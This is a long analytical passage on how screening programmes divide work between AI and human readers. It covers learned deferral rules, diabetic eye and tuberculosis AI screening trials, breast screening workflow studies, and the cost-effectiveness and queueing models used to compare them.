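*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography workshop where the specificity of 197 radiologists fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A rule that treats the reader's accuracy as fixed would send the reader too many cases late in a session, or too few at the start.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a deferral rule that accounts for how many cases the reader has already taken. The simulated reader warms up, reaches a peak and then tires. After the peak, each deferral makes the reader slightly worse at later cases, so the rule learns to save the reader for cases where a person is most useful. The programme can set a minimum and maximum share of cases that go to the reader. This approach beat older deferral methods on four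 image datasets, none from screening.

Mou and colleagues let the deferral rule learn how a reader's accuracy changes over time, with or without feedback on whether the reader's recent answers were right. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over each day of the working week. The area under the ROC curve averaged 0.837 with the new method and 0.792 with ordinary deferral, but they had exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare. They also replayed real answers from three people who had labelled everyday photographs. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, and the smallest gain could be due to chance.

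Feedback made little difference in the photograph experiments. Without it, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points when the reader tired in the expected way. This matters for breast screening, where it can take three years to learn that a reader missed a cancer. A programme could get most of the benefit from a timetable that defers fewer cases late in a session, without tracking anyone's recent mistakes.

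Much of the 2026 evidence on deferral involves no real reader:

| Study | Data | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Dvijotham and colleagues | 25,856 British women in the test set; 23,954 people screened for tuberculosis | Real |
| Sun and colleagues | 324 chest X-rays | Real, but pooled into one reader |
| Zhan | 3,195 retinal photographs | Real for 1,345; generated from experts' outlines of the optic nerve for 1,200; borrowed from similar images for 650 |
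| Zhang and colleagues | 6,160 images of colon tissue, 7,240 of mouse bone, 10,700 photographs and 60,000 small everyday images | Simulated |
| Mou and colleagues | 224,316 chest X-rays | Simulated |

### The records a programme would need

Learning a rule requires the AI score, the reader's decision and confirmation of whether disease was present, all for the same case. Double-reading programmes hold plenty of suitable records. But confirmation takes time, so a programme will always be comparing the AI with its readers as they were some years ago. It can run a new version of the AI on stored images, but it cannot have its former readers read them again. Readers may also behave differently once AI changes the cases they see.

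Individual readers see too few cancers in a year for their sensitivity to be measured precisely. If an English reader with the minimum caseload catches 29 of the year's 36 or so screen-detected cancers, or about 80%, the 95% confidence interval for that reader's true sensitivity runs from roughly 65% to 90%. One year of records therefore cannot reliably distinguish a good reader from an average one, let alone show which cancers each reader detects best. Pooling readers' records, as CoDoC does, is more realistic than routing each case to a particular reader.

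Once the rule is in use, the programme also records fewer reader judgements, because readers don't judge the cases that the AI decides. Mou and colleagues warn that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when a reader has improved, and suggest deferring some cases to check. A screening programme could send a random sample of AI-decided cases to readers, much as English eye programmes regrade a tenth of normal image sets, though this would reduce the number of reads saved by using the AI.

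Managers could use the same records to monitor staff. Mou and colleagues recommend using the records only for deferral decisions and letting experts override the system when it takes cases away from them.

### Rules that clinicians can inspect

CoDoC is easy to inspect because it outputs score bands, which fit into a decision table like any other threshold. A clinician can see which scores go to a person and ask why. Zhan's router combines eight measurements in a neural network, so nobody can write its decisions as a short list of rules.

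A system for allocating donated kidneys offers a compromise. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes two readable models, a single decision tree and a short set of rules. Each model chooses an action only if that action remains the best across the whole range of the model's uncertainty, and otherwise abstains. The readable rules settled the decision for 93.5% of the organs. The rest went to individual review, with a more complex model standing in for the reviewers. A screening programme could use the same design and send undecided cases to human readers.

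### Adding hard clauses to a learned rule

A rule that learns from past results can break a policy unless it is designed or trained to follow it. If the AI was usually right about women with breast lumps, the rule may let the AI close their cases, even though the policy requires a person to read them.

One way to prevent this is to add constraints to the training. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) shows how to find the best rule under limits on the share of cases humans decide, the error rate for a particular diagnosis, or how often the AI decides unfamiliar cases. The framework can also force deferral for certain inputs. However, a limit on a rate holds only on average, so a rule that misses at most 10% of cancers overall may still miss far more in a small group of women.

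The exact solution can also be awkward to use in a clinic. If many cases have the same recorded facts, the rule has to send all of them to a reader or none, and working out which groups to send when reading time is limited can take an impractical amount of computing. Charusaie and Samadi avoid the problem by letting the rule choose at random in some cases, but then two women with the same recorded facts could be handled differently.

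When a clause must hold every time, it is simpler to remove the forbidden action. Zhan's router does this for unavailable experts by setting their scores to minus infinity before it converts scores into probabilities, so their probability is exactly zero. A breast programme could block "AI closes the case" for any woman who reports a lump, and "AI recalls" for everyone. Zhan's router also always allows the AI to decide, and uses it when no expert is free. That default would have to change under a policy that requires a person, and the case should wait instead.

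The programme also has to subtract the reads that its hard clauses use when it sets the learned rule's limit, b. Suppose 10,000 women attend, people can read 3,000 cases, and the clauses send them 1,000. That leaves 2,000 reads for the other 9,000 women, so b is about 22%. If the programme left b at 30%, the rule could send 2,700 cases, 700 more than the readers could handle.

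## The case for letting AI issue the first result for everyone

All the arrangements so far assume that a trained reader can look at the images within a few days. In many places there is no such reader, or the result arrives so late that the patient never acts on it. If AI issues the first result for everyone, patients can have it the same day, and a good result then may help them more than a better one that comes weeks later or not at all. Most of the evidence comes from diabetic eye screening, and some comes from tuberculosis screening.

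### A result before the patient goes home

The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) and a Tanzanian hospital tested this approach on 2,378 people at 24 hospitals (LSHTM, *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*, 2026). Half went through the standard service, where a health worker at another hospital grades the photographs. These patients typically get their result and advice by phone two to four weeks later, according to the trial's protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*. The other half got an AI result immediately, and a health worker discussed it with them.

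Among people whose retinopathy was serious enough to refer, 35.9% of the AI group reached a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group. The AI group also got there sooner, after an average of 10.9 days, compared with 36.9 days for the standard group.

A gap that large can make up for a lot of inaccuracy. If these attendance rates applied to everyone a service correctly refers, an AI system that caught only 51% of serious disease would get as many patients to a clinic as a human grader who caught all of it.

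The Tanzanian trial changed the reader, the timing and the counselling together. A Rwandan trial, reported in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to isolating the timing. AI decided who needed a referral in both groups, but one group heard immediately and the other three to five days later, after human grading. Attendance was 51.5% in the group told immediately and 39.6% in the other, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

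Across six pooled studies, patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI-assisted screening, although the results varied widely. The largest gains, of 37 and 42 percentage points, came where the old policy was to send everyone with diabetes to an eye specialist without screening. Where human graders already screened people, the gains were 12 to 24 points. A country with a working programme therefore has less to gain from speed. Attendance is also only a step towards saving sight, and the UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) found no study that measured whether AI screening prevents vision loss.

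### Direct referral or a human check

Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues (2025), in *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, distinguish two designs. In both, AI closes negative cases without a human reading them. The designs differ only in how they handle the cases that AI calls positive. In automated screening, AI sends these patients straight to a specialist, while in semi-automated screening a human grader checks the cases first.

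Their review includes an analysis of Singapore's national programme that shows the benefit of a human check. Direct referral and the semi-automated design, which includes the check, both caught 89.9% of the disease, but specificity was 81.8% with direct referral and 99.6% with the check. Among 10,000 people who did not need a specialist, direct referral would send 1,820 to one, and the semi-automated design would send 40. The semi-automated design was also slightly cheaper.

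A service that has graders should therefore have them review the positive results, unless it would lose too many patients during the wait. A clinic with no grader has to choose between direct referral and no screening.

### The first autonomous device

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device that could give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* describes the device's two possible results, which are to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to rescreen in 12 months. The FDA created a new regulatory category for such software in its *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*.

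*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at primary care clinics. The researchers compared the software with a specialist reading centre that had wider photographs and cross-sectional retinal scans from optical coherence tomography (OCT). The software caught 87.2% of the people with more than mild retinopathy, against a target of 85%, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could be slightly below the target. Nearly a quarter of the participants had more than mild retinopathy, so about three in four referrals were correct.

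By 2026 the manufacturer was reporting use in more than 1,000 clinics, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. A competitor, EyeArt, received clearance in 2020. In August 2026, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* reported three pivotal studies of another system, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients. Most of the researchers, who include Dvey-Aharon and Livne, work for the system's maker. All these devices are used to decide who should see a specialist, and the specialist still makes the diagnosis.

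Poor photographs are a bigger problem in everyday clinics than in the pivotal trial. In that trial, 96.1% of participants had usable images, but in three of the six studies of referral uptake that Leigh and colleagues pooled, between 29% and 58% of images were ungradable. Staff had taken some or all of those photographs without drops to widen the pupils. A service that refers everyone whose photographs fail could send a third of its patients to a specialist before finding any disease.

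### Two options for the NHS

England is considering two forms of semi-automated screening. In both, AI looks at every set of photographs first and closes most of those it finds normal. The rest, plus a small sample of the normal ones, go to the primary grader and through the usual pathway if the AI acts as a filter, or straight to the secondary grader if it replaces the primary grader. Scotland has used an automated grader since 2011, followed by three levels of human grading.

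The best English evidence comes from Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. They invited 25 manufacturers to submit software, and eight took part. The researchers ran all eight products on 202,886 screening visits in north-east London from 2021 and 2022, and compared the results with the final human grades:

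| Final human grade | Share flagged by AI, from lowest to highest product |
|---|---|
| Any referable disease | 83.7% to 98.7% |
| Mild-to-moderate retinopathy with disease at the macula | 79.5% to 98.3% |
| R2 (pre-proliferative) | 96.7% to 99.8% |
| R3 (proliferative) | 95.8% to 99.5% |
| No retinopathy | 4.3% to 61.4% |

The products did well on the disease most likely to cause sight loss. For comparison, primary graders in two London programmes referred 96.4% of patients with active proliferative disease between 2014 and 2022. England expects its graders to catch more than 85% of referable disease, and the weakest product did not meet that standard.

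False alarm rates varied far more, by up to 44 percentage points between groups of patients even for a single product. Some of these alarms may have been correct. Nine in ten of the cases that a primary grader called normal had no second human grade, so if AI spotted disease that the grader had missed, the finding usually counted as a false alarm.

The false alarm rate largely determines how much work each option saves. The table below applies the lowest and highest rates to 1,000 patients, of whom 338 have some retinopathy (the UK proportion in 2017). It assumes that the AI flags all 338, that human graders make no mistakes, and that a tenth of normal results get a further check. It leaves out arbitration and ungradable images.

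| | Primary reads | Secondary reads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human grading only | 1,000 | 404 | 1,404 |
| AI as filter, 4.3% false alarms | 430 | 347 | 777 |
| AI as filter, 61.4% false alarms | 770 | 381 | 1,151 |
| AI replaces primary grader, 4.3% false alarms | 0 | 430 | 430 |
| AI replaces primary grader, 61.4% false alarms | 0 | 770 | 770 |

Replacing the primary grader with AI saves more reads than using AI as a filter, but it sends every false alarm to the secondary graders. With the worst product, their work would nearly double. If AI were used as a filter, the primary graders would remove those false alarms first.

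The UK National Screening Committee's review found that three of the eight products (EyeArt, EyeCheckup AI and NEC) matched human graders' sensitivity for referable disease across age and ethnic groups, with lower specificity. It concluded that the evidence was sufficient to test such products in working NHS services, in either role, but not to adopt them, because no study had measured the final result when AI grades first and secondary and arbitration graders follow, as they would in England. The review also suggested checking more than a tenth of the AI's normal results at first.

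The UK National Screening Committee still does not recommend automated grading. It took comments on the review until 3 August 2026 and will consider them before it updates its recommendation (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

AI that looks only for diabetic damage also cannot report anything else. Graders in England send photographs that show other eye diseases to the referral outcome grader. If AI closes those cases as free of retinopathy, nobody will see the other disease unless the case is in the sample for checking.

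### AI as one of two first readers

In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a more cautious design in which a person still reads every image. They used 6,904 stored photographs from a hospital in Seoul, each already labelled independently by three retina specialists. AI and one specialist gave the first two opinions, and a second specialist's label settled any disagreement. They compared this design with one in which two specialists gave the first two opinions and the third settled disagreements.

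Each image needed 1.02 to 1.11 human reads instead of 2.00 to 2.10. Accuracy depended on the disease:

| | Sensitivity, specialists only | Sensitivity, AI and specialists | Specificity, AI and specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 97.4% | 95.9% to 96.8% | 99.9% to 100% |
| Retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein) | 98.2% | 98.5% to 99.4% | 100% |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 84.5% | 84.2% to 95.0% | 97.8% to 99.7% |

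The ranges cover the three possible pairs of specialists. For diabetic retinopathy, none of the differences in sensitivity was statistically significant, but all three pairings with AI missed more disease, between three and eight more of the 538 affected images. The specialists disagreed much more about macular degeneration, and sensitivity for it rose only when the pair included the specialist who diagnosed it most often. Cautious arbitrators overturned many of the AI's correct findings.

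The results for AI alone are a warning against dropping the human read. The manufacturer had set the threshold to catch 99% of cases, but on these photographs the software caught 93.1% of diabetic retinopathy. It missed 37 affected images, while the specialists working together missed about 14. Adding specialists to the AI recovered 17 to 20 of the 37. The comparison favours the specialists somewhat, because their own labels helped define the correct answer. Two of the four authors work for VUNO, which makes the software.

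### Tuberculosis

Tuberculosis programmes use chest X-rays to decide who needs a more expensive test, and many countries with a lot of tuberculosis have few radiologists. In its 2021 screening guidelines, the World Health Organization (WHO) advised that programmes may use software in place of human readers for digital chest X-rays. This conditional recommendation covers people aged 15 and over in groups WHO thinks should be screened. These groups include people with HIV, close contacts of patients, prisoners, miners exposed to silica dust, and everyone in areas where at least 0.5% of people have the disease.

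A high X-ray score leads to a rapid sputum test such as Xpert, rather than a diagnosis. A false alarm therefore usually means one more test, and the patient doesn't start treatment based on the score.

WHO set no universal threshold, because the same score can mean different things with different products and populations. Its calibration toolkit suggests that a programme give both the X-ray and the sputum test to a sample of local people, then work out how many cases each threshold would find and how many sputum tests it would require. If 100 of 10,000 people have tuberculosis, a threshold with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity finds 90 of them and requires 2,070 sputum tests. A lower threshold, with 95% sensitivity and 65% specificity, finds 95 and requires 3,560. The programme has to decide whether it can afford about 300 more tests for each extra patient found, or whether those tests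 would find more disease in another district.

The Dhaka study by Dvijotham and colleagues supports letting AI choose whom to test, since radiologists added nothing significant to the two best products.

### Where full automation is easier to defend

Four features make an AI error less harmful or a human read harder to get. Breast screening lacks most of them:

| | Diabetic eye screening | Tuberculosis screening | Breast screening in England |
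|---|---|---|---|
| Check after a positive | A grader looks at the photographs, or staff take an OCT scan | Sputum test | A clinic visit for more imaging and sometimes a biopsy |
| Next screening | One or two years | Varies, and may never come | Three years |
| Course of the disease | Usually slow and in stages | Can worsen and spread to others | Varies greatly between tumours |
| Supply of readers | Very short in Tanzania, strained in England | Very short in many affected countries | Strained, but two people still read every case |

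False alarms are tolerable when the confirmatory test is cheap. In eye screening, that test can also use AI. HealthDay's *AI-OCT-Based System Noninferior for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection* (2026) describes a trial in 276 people whose photographs suggested swelling at the macula. When software also read an OCT scan before referral, the share of unnecessary referrals fell from 69.1% to 24.1%, and no case was missed. In breast screening, by contrast, each recall takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, and the disease is much rarer. In a population where 9 in 1,000 women have cancer, a test as accurate as IDx-DR would recall about 12 healthy women for every cancer it found.

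Frequent rescreening gives a programme another chance to catch what it missed, but this is less likely to help if the same software reads the images each time. An eye with a sign that the AI cannot recognise may get a normal result every year. In England, two normal or low-risk results in a row also lengthen the interval from one year to two, so a repeated error would delay the next check. A programme could require a human read before it lengthens anyone's interval. People are not regularly rescreened for tuberculosis, and the disease does not reliably progress slowly, so the case for AI there rests on the sputum test and the lack of radiologists.

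Breast screening comes closest to having the shortage of readers that would support letting AI issue the first result. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, says that more than a fifth of breast radiologists will retire by 2030, according to unwire.hk's *英啟動全球最大 AI 乳癌普查試驗 測試多數影像改由一名專科覆核* (2026). In the large German simulation by Fisches and colleagues, AI alone matched double reading with fewer recalls, so accuracy may not be an obstacle either. But a faster first result would add little, because the first reader in the London services typically read a woman's images two days after her appointment, whereas patients in the standard Tanzanian service waited weeks for a phone call. A country with no one to read mammograms would face a different choice, though it would also need people to carry out the biopsies and treat the cancers.

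## What should the workflow be optimised for?

A programme that is short of readers and one that worries about missed cancers could study the same trial and choose different workflows, and neither would be wrong. Each has to decide what it wants to minimise and which results it would refuse at any price. Written out in full, the problem is to choose the routing rule and its thresholds to minimise

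expected cost per person screened = AI fee + cost of human reading + cost of false recalls + loss from missed disease

within four limits:

- Sensitivity stays above a floor.
- The recall rate stays below a ceiling.
- The reading fits into the hours that readers can work.
- Every hard clause in the reading policy holds.

Missed disease already appears in the cost, but people disagree widely about how high to set the figure for a missed cancer. The floor on sensitivity protects patients if the programme has set that figure too low. The limits can conflict, because there may be no workflow that finds enough cancers with the readers available. Changing the threshold won't help then, and the programme has to hire people or relax a limit.

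Hard clauses rule out some workflows regardless of cost. For example, "A person reads every image" excludes every design in which AI closes cases that no person has read. A programme can find out how much such a clause adds to the cost by solving the optimisation problem with and without it.

### Comparing workflows without prices

A programme can rule out some workflows without deciding how to weigh missed cancers against recalls and reads. If one workflow finds as many cancers as another but needs fewer recalls and reads, the programme has no reason to choose the other. The remaining workflows form the Pareto front, where doing better on one measure always means doing worse on at least one other.

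GEMINI, the Aberdeen study, offers the fullest menu to compare. de Vries and colleagues specified 17 workflows before they collected any data and evaluated them on 10,889 women. Only one ran live in its entirety: the safety net, the extra review of cases that only the AI had flagged. The team simulated the same safety net at a stricter threshold, five ways of replacing the second reader, and ten combinations of the two ideas, some of which used the live results. The table compares eight of the 17 with ordinary double reading, which found 106 cancers:

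| Workflow | Cancers found | Recalls | Human reads | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety net alone | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% | Live |
| Safety net alone, stricter threshold | +9.4% | +9.3% | +4% | Simulated |
| AI as second reader when it and the first reader see no reason for recall | No change | −12.2% | −37% | Simulated |
| AI as second reader whenever it and the first reader agree | One fewer | −5.8% | −44% | Simulated |
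| Primary workflow: the third row plus the live safety net | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% | Part live |
| Three similar combinations with other thresholds | +8.5% to +9.4% | −2.9% to −5.6% | −33% to −36% | Simulated or part live |

The figures for reads assume one extra reviewer; with three, the primary workflow saves only 19%.

The safety net alone is not on the front, because the primary workflow finds the same cancers with fewer recalls and fewer reads. Ordinary double reading is not on it either, because the workflow in the third row matches its detection with fewer recalls and reads. The last four rows are all on the front. A service that mainly wants fewer recalls would choose the third row, and one that mainly wants to find more cancers would choose the primary workflow.

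The choice between workflows with similar results depends on very few women. The increases of 10.4%, 9.4% and 8.5% represent 11, 10 and 9 extra cancers, so another year's screening could easily reverse the order. de Vries and colleagues also do not yet have three years of follow-up for interval cancers, so nobody can check whether any of the 17 workflows meets a minimum true sensitivity.

### When a read stops paying

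Choosing a point on the front does require prices. The simplest case is a single examination that AI has scored as low-risk, where the programme has to decide whether a person should read it. Let p be the probability that the woman has cancer. Reading her images has a certain cost, and it may also lead to a false recall. In return, the reader may catch a cancer. The read is worth its cost if

p × reader's sensitivity × loss from a miss > cost of a read + expected cost of a false recall.

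Rearranging this gives the break-even probability, below which the programme should close the case unread:

break-even p = (cost of a read + expected cost of a false recall) ÷ (reader's sensitivity × loss from a miss).

As an illustration, suppose a read costs £5, the reader's sensitivity is 0.8 and a miss costs £50,000. If the reader falsely recalls 3% of healthy women and each false recall costs £200, false recalls add an expected £6 per healthy woman. The break-even probability is then £11 ÷ £40,000, or about 1 in 3,600. Doubling the cost of a miss halves the break-even probability to about 1 in 7,300, so people would read more cases.

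Scarce reader time raises the break-even probability. If reading a low-risk mammogram delays a radiologist's clinic for recalled women, the cost of the read includes the harm from that delay. If that brings the cost to £10 a read, the break-even probability rises to 1 in 2,500. Learned deferral uses a higher threshold for the same reason when people can take only a limited share of the cases.

The loss from a miss is how much worse it is to find a cancer later than to find it now, averaged over all the cancers a reader might catch. A slow tumour that the next screening will find adds little to this average, and an overdiagnosed one can reduce it, because the woman would have been better off not knowing about it.

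Programmes can rarely observe p directly, but they can count the cancers their reads find, and that count already reflects the reader's sensitivity. With the values above, a read is worth its cost if it finds at least one cancer in about 4,500 examinations. In MASAI, the Swedish trial, radiologists found one in 5,077 among examinations with scores of 1 to 7, just short of that threshold. Those reads would be worth their cost if a miss cost more than about £56,000. A programme with similar costs that insists on them implicitly values a miss at least that highly, unless it has other reasons for wanting a person to look.

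The test has to be applied to the last group of cases that a threshold closes, because the average over all closed cases can be misleading. In the million stored Norwegian examinations, the lowest-scoring half contained 21 of the cancers that double reading had found, or one in 24,000 examinations. The next 20% contained 86, or one in 2,400. Closing a case in either group would save two reads, so at £5 each the break-even point is one cancer found per 3,100 examinations. The cases in the second group are therefore worth reading, and the threshold should be somewhere between 50% and 70%. The average would hide this, because the lowest-scoring 70% as a whole contained 107 cancers, or one in 6,700 examinations, which passes the test for closing.

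### What the cost models count

Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making*, built a fuller version of this calculation for single reading in the United States. They compared a radiologist working alone, AI working alone, and delegation, in which AI closes the lowest scores and a radiologist decides the rest. The cost of delegation is

The average cost per person screened is the AI fee + (share passed to a radiologist × cost of a read) + (share recalled × cost of follow-up) + (share with a missed cancer × cost of litigation).

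Ahsen and colleagues tested the three options with scores from 18 algorithms entered in a public contest. Delegation to the best algorithm was cheapest. With low AI and litigation costs, it reduced the cost per mammogram from $498 to $344, which they report as a saving of 30.1%, although the dollar figures give 31%. With high costs, the saving was 17.5%, and only the four best algorithms were worth using. They chose each threshold on the same mammograms they used to measure the savings, so a new service would probably save less.

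Two other assumptions matter even more. The model treats every missed cancer as though it ended in a malpractice payout, and it leaves out the woman's own loss of health. It sets the hospital's cost for a miss at $756,156 or $1,157,866, which are inflation-adjusted payouts from malpractice claims. With the lower set of costs, the break-even probability is about 1 in 2,300. This is close to the illustrative British figure, even though Ahsen and colleagues price a read at $167, because the break-even probability depends only on the ratio of the costs.

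The other assumption is that 0.127% of women have cancer, the rate in the general population. The contest data contained more, so the researchers left out cancer cases until the rate matched. English screening finds cancer in about 0.9% of women, seven times the assumed rate. Ahsen and colleagues show that the best strategy can change when prevalence passes the point at which recalling everyone would cost the same as recalling no one. This threshold is the cost of follow-up divided by the cost of litigation. With the lower costs it is 0.16%, which is above the assumed rate but well below the rate in a typical screening population. The savings may therefore not carry over to an organised programme.

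Models from Sweden, Singapore and the UK measure health directly in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health.

Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, simulated 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74. In the main scenario, one radiologist reads the examinations with AI scores of 1 to 7 and two read the rest. This avoids 11,810 reads and saves €20,703, but the AI licence costs €20,840. The workflow saves money overall only because finding cancers earlier cuts treatment costs by €59,872. The women gain 10.8 QALYs in total. If no radiologist reads the examinations scored 1 to 7 and one reads the rest, screening costs fall by €29,376, but the gain is only 5.2 QALYs because the model assumes that this workflow finds 9% fewer cancers.

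The health gains estimated by Lyth and colleagues depend on the generous assumption that every extra cancer found with AI would otherwise have appeared between screenings. This nearly halves the modelled rate of interval cancers, from 0.15% to 0.08% a year among women aged 55 to 74. MASAI later reported an interval cancer rate only 12% lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

Goh, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, modelled 10,000 women over 50 years:

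| | Sensitivity | Specificity | False positives | Cost compared with double reading | QALYs gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 69.1% | 95.4% | 1,761 | – | – |
| One reader plus AI | 71.5% | 96.8% | 1,225 | SGD 316,000 less | 15.9 |
| AI alone | 80.5% | 89.3% | 4,096 | SGD 1.35 million more | 72.0 |

Goh and colleagues favour one reader plus AI, which is the cheapest option and has the fewest false positives. If health is the aim, their figures support AI alone. Moving from one reader plus AI to AI alone costs another SGD 1.67 million and gains 56 QALYs. That is about SGD 30,000 per QALY, within the SGD 50,000 they consider good value. However, the comparison changes the threshold as well as the workflow. The AI working alone operates at a much more sensitive setting than the readers do, and a less sensitive one would have reduced both its false positives and its health gain.

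*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) applied accuracy results from the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study to the English programme. AI alone saved £160 per woman invited. One reader plus AI saved £31 and gained more health, while two readers plus AI gained the most but cost £73 more than double reading. This is £317,000 per extra QALY, far above the £20,000 the NHS uses as a guide.

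AI alone has the lowest cost here because Hill and Roadevin put the staff cost of a read at £25.11. Lyth and colleagues' Swedish estimate is €2.70, which they calculated by dividing a radiologist's hourly cost by 29 examinations. With the other illustrative values unchanged, the break-even probability is about 1 in 4,800 using the Swedish estimate and 1 in 1,300 using the British one. Analysts who agree on the clinical evidence could therefore recommend quite different thresholds because they cost staff time differently.

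The British results also show why a programme might want to set limits as well as minimise cost. For every 100,000 women invited, AI alone led to 29 more deaths from breast cancer than one reader plus AI, though ten fewer than double reading. Minimising cost at £20,000 per QALY selects AI alone, so a programme that refused to accept those 29 extra deaths would need to set a higher minimum sensitivity.

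In all three countries, the cheapest workflow and the one with the largest health gain are different:

| Model | Cheapest | Largest health gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lyth and colleagues, Sweden (screening costs only) | AI closes low scores, one person reads the rest | One reader for low scores, two for the rest |
| Goh and colleagues, Singapore | One reader plus AI | AI alone |
| Hill and Roadevin, UK | AI alone | Two readers plus AI |

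AI alone appears in both columns because the models use different estimates of the AI's accuracy. A programme should therefore run such a model with its own AI's results before relying on the ranking.

### Accuracy and value

Developers often set a threshold where sensitivity and specificity are best balanced, which treats a percentage point of one as equal to a percentage point of the other. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence*, tested whether that is also the best setting for a programme. They took one AI system for diabetic eye screening, varied its threshold to give 1,100 pairs of sensitivity and specificity, and simulated 30 years of annual screening for 251,535 people in China:

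| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 93.3% | 87.7% | – | – |
| Cheapest of the worthwhile settings | 88.2% | 90.3% | $5.5 million less | 1,490 fewer |
| Most cost-effective | 96.3% | 80.4% | $14.8 million more | 839 more |

Wang and colleagues called a setting cost-effective if each extra QALY cost less than $30,828, three times China's income per person. They then picked the qualifying setting with the largest health gain. The last increase in sensitivity, from 95.8% to 96.3%, cost about $29,000 per extra QALY, so under the same rule a slightly poorer country should have chosen a lower sensitivity.

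The best setting also depends on prevalence. It was 95.8% sensitivity where 4% of patients had disease that needed referral, and 96.6% where 12% did. At 8% prevalence, moving from the most accurate to the most cost-effective setting caught 604 more patients in one round of screening and caused 16,909 more false alarms, or 28 for each extra patient caught.

A programme can also change who makes the decision. Wang, Han and colleagues compared 270 scenarios in *What is the role of human decisions* and found that annual screening by AI and human graders together was the most cost-effective. Compared with existing practice, it saved $1.32 million and gained about 15 QALYs per 100,000 people.

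Rule-out poses the same problem in a sharper form. In a simulation it can only lower sensitivity and raise specificity, so those two measures cannot settle whether it is an improvement. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, combine them into one score. Most of the team work at the FDA. Their method needs one number, the relative utility:

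relative utility = benefit of catching a cancer instead of missing it ÷ benefit of clearing a healthy woman instead of recalling her.

They use 162 for the United States and 111 for Europe. In other words, European programmes behave as though finding one more cancer were worth 111 false recalls. A workflow's score is then

detection rate − recall rate ÷ (1 + relative utility).

This formula uses only figures that a programme knows soon after screening. With a relative utility of 111, losing one cancer is acceptable only if it avoids at least 112 recalls, including the recall of the woman with the lost cancer. Fan and colleagues applied the score to an earlier Norwegian simulation of rule-out:

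| Share of cases AI closes | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalls per 1,000 | Recalls avoided per cancer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 32 | – |
| 30% | 6.0 | 26 | 60 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 21 | 37 |
| 70% | 5.3 | 12 | 25 |

None of the settings comes close to 112, so each lowers the score, by 1.5% when AI closes 30% of cases and by 11% when it closes 70%. However, the score does not include reading time, and Fan and colleagues suggest that the saved reads could make up for a small fall in the score.

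The relative utility is open to challenge. Researchers estimated it from the trade-off that radiologists already make, assuming that experienced radiologists make the right one. If American radiologists recall too many women, perhaps because they fear being sued, then 162 is too high, and the score will favour workflows that also recall too many.

### Reads and minutes

All these calculations need a cost for human work, and the number of reads is a poor guide to it. Hovda and colleagues estimated how long radiologists spend on each part of the Norwegian programme. Their figures give an average for every woman screened:

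| Task | Share of examinations | Radiologist minutes each time | Minutes per woman screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reads | 100% | 2 | 2.0 |
| Consensus meeting | 7.2% | 12.5 | 0.9 |
| Assessment after recall | 3.2% | 60 | 1.9 |
| Total | | | 4.8 |

Replacing one reader with AI halves the reads but saves only one minute in 4.8, or 21% of the time that radiologists spend on screening. Extra recalls would quickly use up that minute, and raising the share of cases that go to a meeting to 10% would use about a third of it. Hovda and colleagues deliberately rounded their times up. The average read took 41 seconds, so the true saving may be closer to 0.7 minutes than to one.

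Counting reads can also overstate how much staff time a workflow takes. In GEMINI, the extra review of 1,345 flagged cases counts as 1,345 reads for each person on the panel. But 63% of these reviews took no more than 30 seconds. Based on the midpoint of each recorded time range, the whole set took about 12 hours, or 35 hours of staff time with three people present. Readers dismissed more than half of the flags because earlier images showed nothing had changed, so software that compares old and new images might avoid much of this work.

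### Queues

Average minutes do not determine how long a woman waits for her result, because waiting also depends on how busy the readers are and how much the cases vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from the mathematics of queues to work that people share with AI. For cases that arrive at random and wait for a single team,

average wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × (1 + variability) ÷ 2 × average time per case.

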